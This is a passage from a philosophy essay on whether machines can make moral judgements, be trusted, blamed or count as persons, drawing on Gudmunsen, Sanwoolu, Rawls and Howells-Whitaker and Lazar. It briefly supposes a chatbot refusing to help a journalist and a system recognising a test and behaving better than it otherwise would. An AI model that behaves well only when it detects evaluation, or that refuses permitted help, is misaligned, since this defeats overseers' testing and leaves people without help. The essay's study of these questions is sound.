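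People who can ask whether what they want is good do not always ask. Midas presumably knew the difference between what he wanted and what was good, but he still wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

### A machine that judges for itself

Sparks accepts that a machine that makes moral judgements may get them wrong and would have a kind of freedom, and that some people would prefer machines to pursue only the goals they are given. They have a point. Huck did right because he couldn't bring himself to act on his moral judgement, and a machine with his conscience and a stronger will would have handed Jim over. Developers can also run many copies of one system, which might all make the same mistake at once.

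A machine that can make moral judgements need not be permitted to act alone. A hospital porter who thinks a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong patient should say so, and may refuse to wheel the patient in, but he shouldn't take over the operation. A machine could likewise be free to object or decline, but not to impose its own plan. This would limit the harm it could do by judging badly but not eliminate it, since refusing to help can also hurt people. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help a journalist get around a censor.

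Many machines need no judgement of their own. A station's cleaning robot has to leave belongings alone and keep out of people's way, and the stationmaster can deal with anything unusual. He has already considered whether the robot's job is worth doing and how far it may go.

The philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu thinks dispositions might be enough for much more than cleaning. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), she grants that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that they could still behave as Kant's ethics requires. She compares them to children, who copy the honesty of adults before they are full moral agents. Critics complain that Kant's principles ignore context, such as whether someone made a promise under duress. Sanwoolu replies that the networks behind language models are designed to be sensitive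 to context, and so can do part of what Kantians rely on practical judgement to do.

The comparison with children supports her only up to a point. Parents can be content with imitation because they are there to correct it, and they expect the child to manage without them eventually. A system that will work unsupervised in situations its developers never considered is more like the grown child. A system that could tell which promises are binding in cases nobody had shown it would already be doing part of what Mara can't.

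### Trust, praise and blame

Suppose Ben leaves his wallet with Mara while he swims. If trusting her means expecting her to give it back, he needs only good evidence about how she behaves when it matters, such as evidence of competence in Haas and colleagues' sense. But people often mean more by trust. Ben would be annoyed if a ticket machine kept his money, but he would feel betrayed if a friend spent it, because he had counted on her to recognise that it was his. He can't count on Mara for that, so he can't trust her in this fuller sense. He relies instead on her fondness for him.

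Praise depends less on prediction. Joyce is willing to praise his kindly villagers. If moral worth depends on acting for the reasons that make an act right, Mara can earn it by returning the wallet so that Ben can pay his rent. The old cleaning robot may be more reliable with a wallet, but it can't earn moral worth.

Now suppose Mara spends the money on her son's debts. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) uses a standard account on which an agent is responsible for an act if it is aware of the relevant consequences and controls what it does. Mara knew that Ben might lose his room, and nobody forced her. So she seems to be to blame for caring too little about what would happen to him.

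But when Ben tells her that she had no right to the money, she understands only that he is angry. She may repay him to cheer him up, but she can't admit that she wronged him. Ben can only try to change what she does, such as by showing her his eviction notice or leaving his wallet somewhere else next time.

People blame wrongdoers who saw nothing wrong in what they did, such as some slave-owners. But those slave-owners had the concept of wrongness and could have applied it to themselves. Mara's lack of that concept seems a fairly good excuse for breaking a promise but a much worse one for cruelty, since nobody needs the concept to notice that a man is in agony.

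Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must both respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, because an agent that isn't autonomous can't be responsible. On this view, artificial agents normally fail to do both at once. The main example is an imaginary "Moral Decision Machine", which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. Gudmunsen grants that the machine responds to moral reasons as people do, but holds that it isn't autonomous because it always defers to the people whose decisions it stores, much as Eleanor deferred to her friend about meat.

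Design can also undermine autonomy. On Gudmunsen's account, an agent has the right kind of history only if no other agent is the causal source of its actions. If a designer fixes what a machine will do, the designer is the source of its actions, so the machine is not responsible for them. Design need not always have this effect, and the thesis proposes evolving artificial agents in simulated environments, where selection rather than a person would shape them.

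Ben's mother shaped him too, but so did his friends and his own mistakes, and she did not determine each thing he would do. It is harder to say how a language model compares. Millions of people wrote the text it learned from, and none of them was trying to design it. Post-training looks much more like design, since developers choose which answers to encourage. If the developers' choices explain an act, Gudmunsen's argument suggests blaming them for it. If nothing so definite explains the act, the model's history is less of an obstacle to its autonomy, and it is less clear that anyone else is to blame. Evolving a machine might make blame even harder to assign, because it would weaken the connection between the developers' choices and the machine's acts before anyone knew whether the machine could be responsible for them.

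Gudmunsen also thinks concepts play a part in responsibility. In the thesis's broad sense, even bees respond to moral reasons, but humans respond to them adequately only because they have conceptual capacities as well as biological and psychological ones. Mara has the feelings and the insight into other people, so if she responds inadequately, the most likely reason is that she lacks the concept of "ought".

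### Acting from a principle

A person who can answer to others can usually make claims on them as well. The political philosopher John Rawls connected the two, holding that people have full standing in questions of political justice because they have two capacities. One is to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes their own lives go well. The other is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand principles of fair cooperation, apply them, and act because of them, not merely in accordance with them.

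Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle have both capacities, and would then be a person with claims of its own. They don't think any current system has them, or that future systems will unless developers deliberately build them in. They also don't think artificial persons should simply receive the same rights as humans, from whom they would differ in many ways.

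The hard part is acting from a principle, which sounds like a matter of inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls included this requirement to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them and will defect once they have the upper hand. On this reading, the problem with such citizens is that their compliance is fragile. An agent therefore acts from a principle if its commitment to that principle holds as circumstances change, even when the agent would benefit from breaking it.

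Researchers could test this by putting a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, to see whether it still respected the losing side's rights when it won. They could run many variations, which they can't do with a human citizen. However, a system might recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people can't be certain of their own motives either, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine.

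A lasting commitment need not be a commitment to a principle. If Mara loved her neighbours enough, she would respect them whether she was winning or losing, without any idea that fairness required it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can exclude her because a sense of justice also involves understanding and applying principles. But a system could pass each part of the test separately if it explained the principle of equal rights perfectly, applied it whenever anyone asked, and respected people's rights only because training had given it an unrelated aversion to conflict.

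Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that altering a model's internal states, as Zhao and colleagues did for harm, could help show whether the principle produces the decision. A simpler check would be to test the system in cases where fairness requires a quarrel. It should start one if it acts from the principle and keep quiet if it acts from a dislike of conflict.

Rawls's account also has an awkward result for Mara. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain that, on his view, respecting people means justifying one's conduct to them in terms they could see as reasonable. An agent needs a sense of justice to offer such justifications, and aims of its own to be owed them. Mara has aims but no sense of justice, so she seems to lack full standing. Rawls can soften this result because he requires only the capacity for a sense of justice, and Mara would probably have acquired one if she had grown up in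 Ben's town. But it would be strange if her standing depended on that. If Ben dammed the stream that waters her garden, he would owe her a reason, even though she couldn't think that he owed her one.
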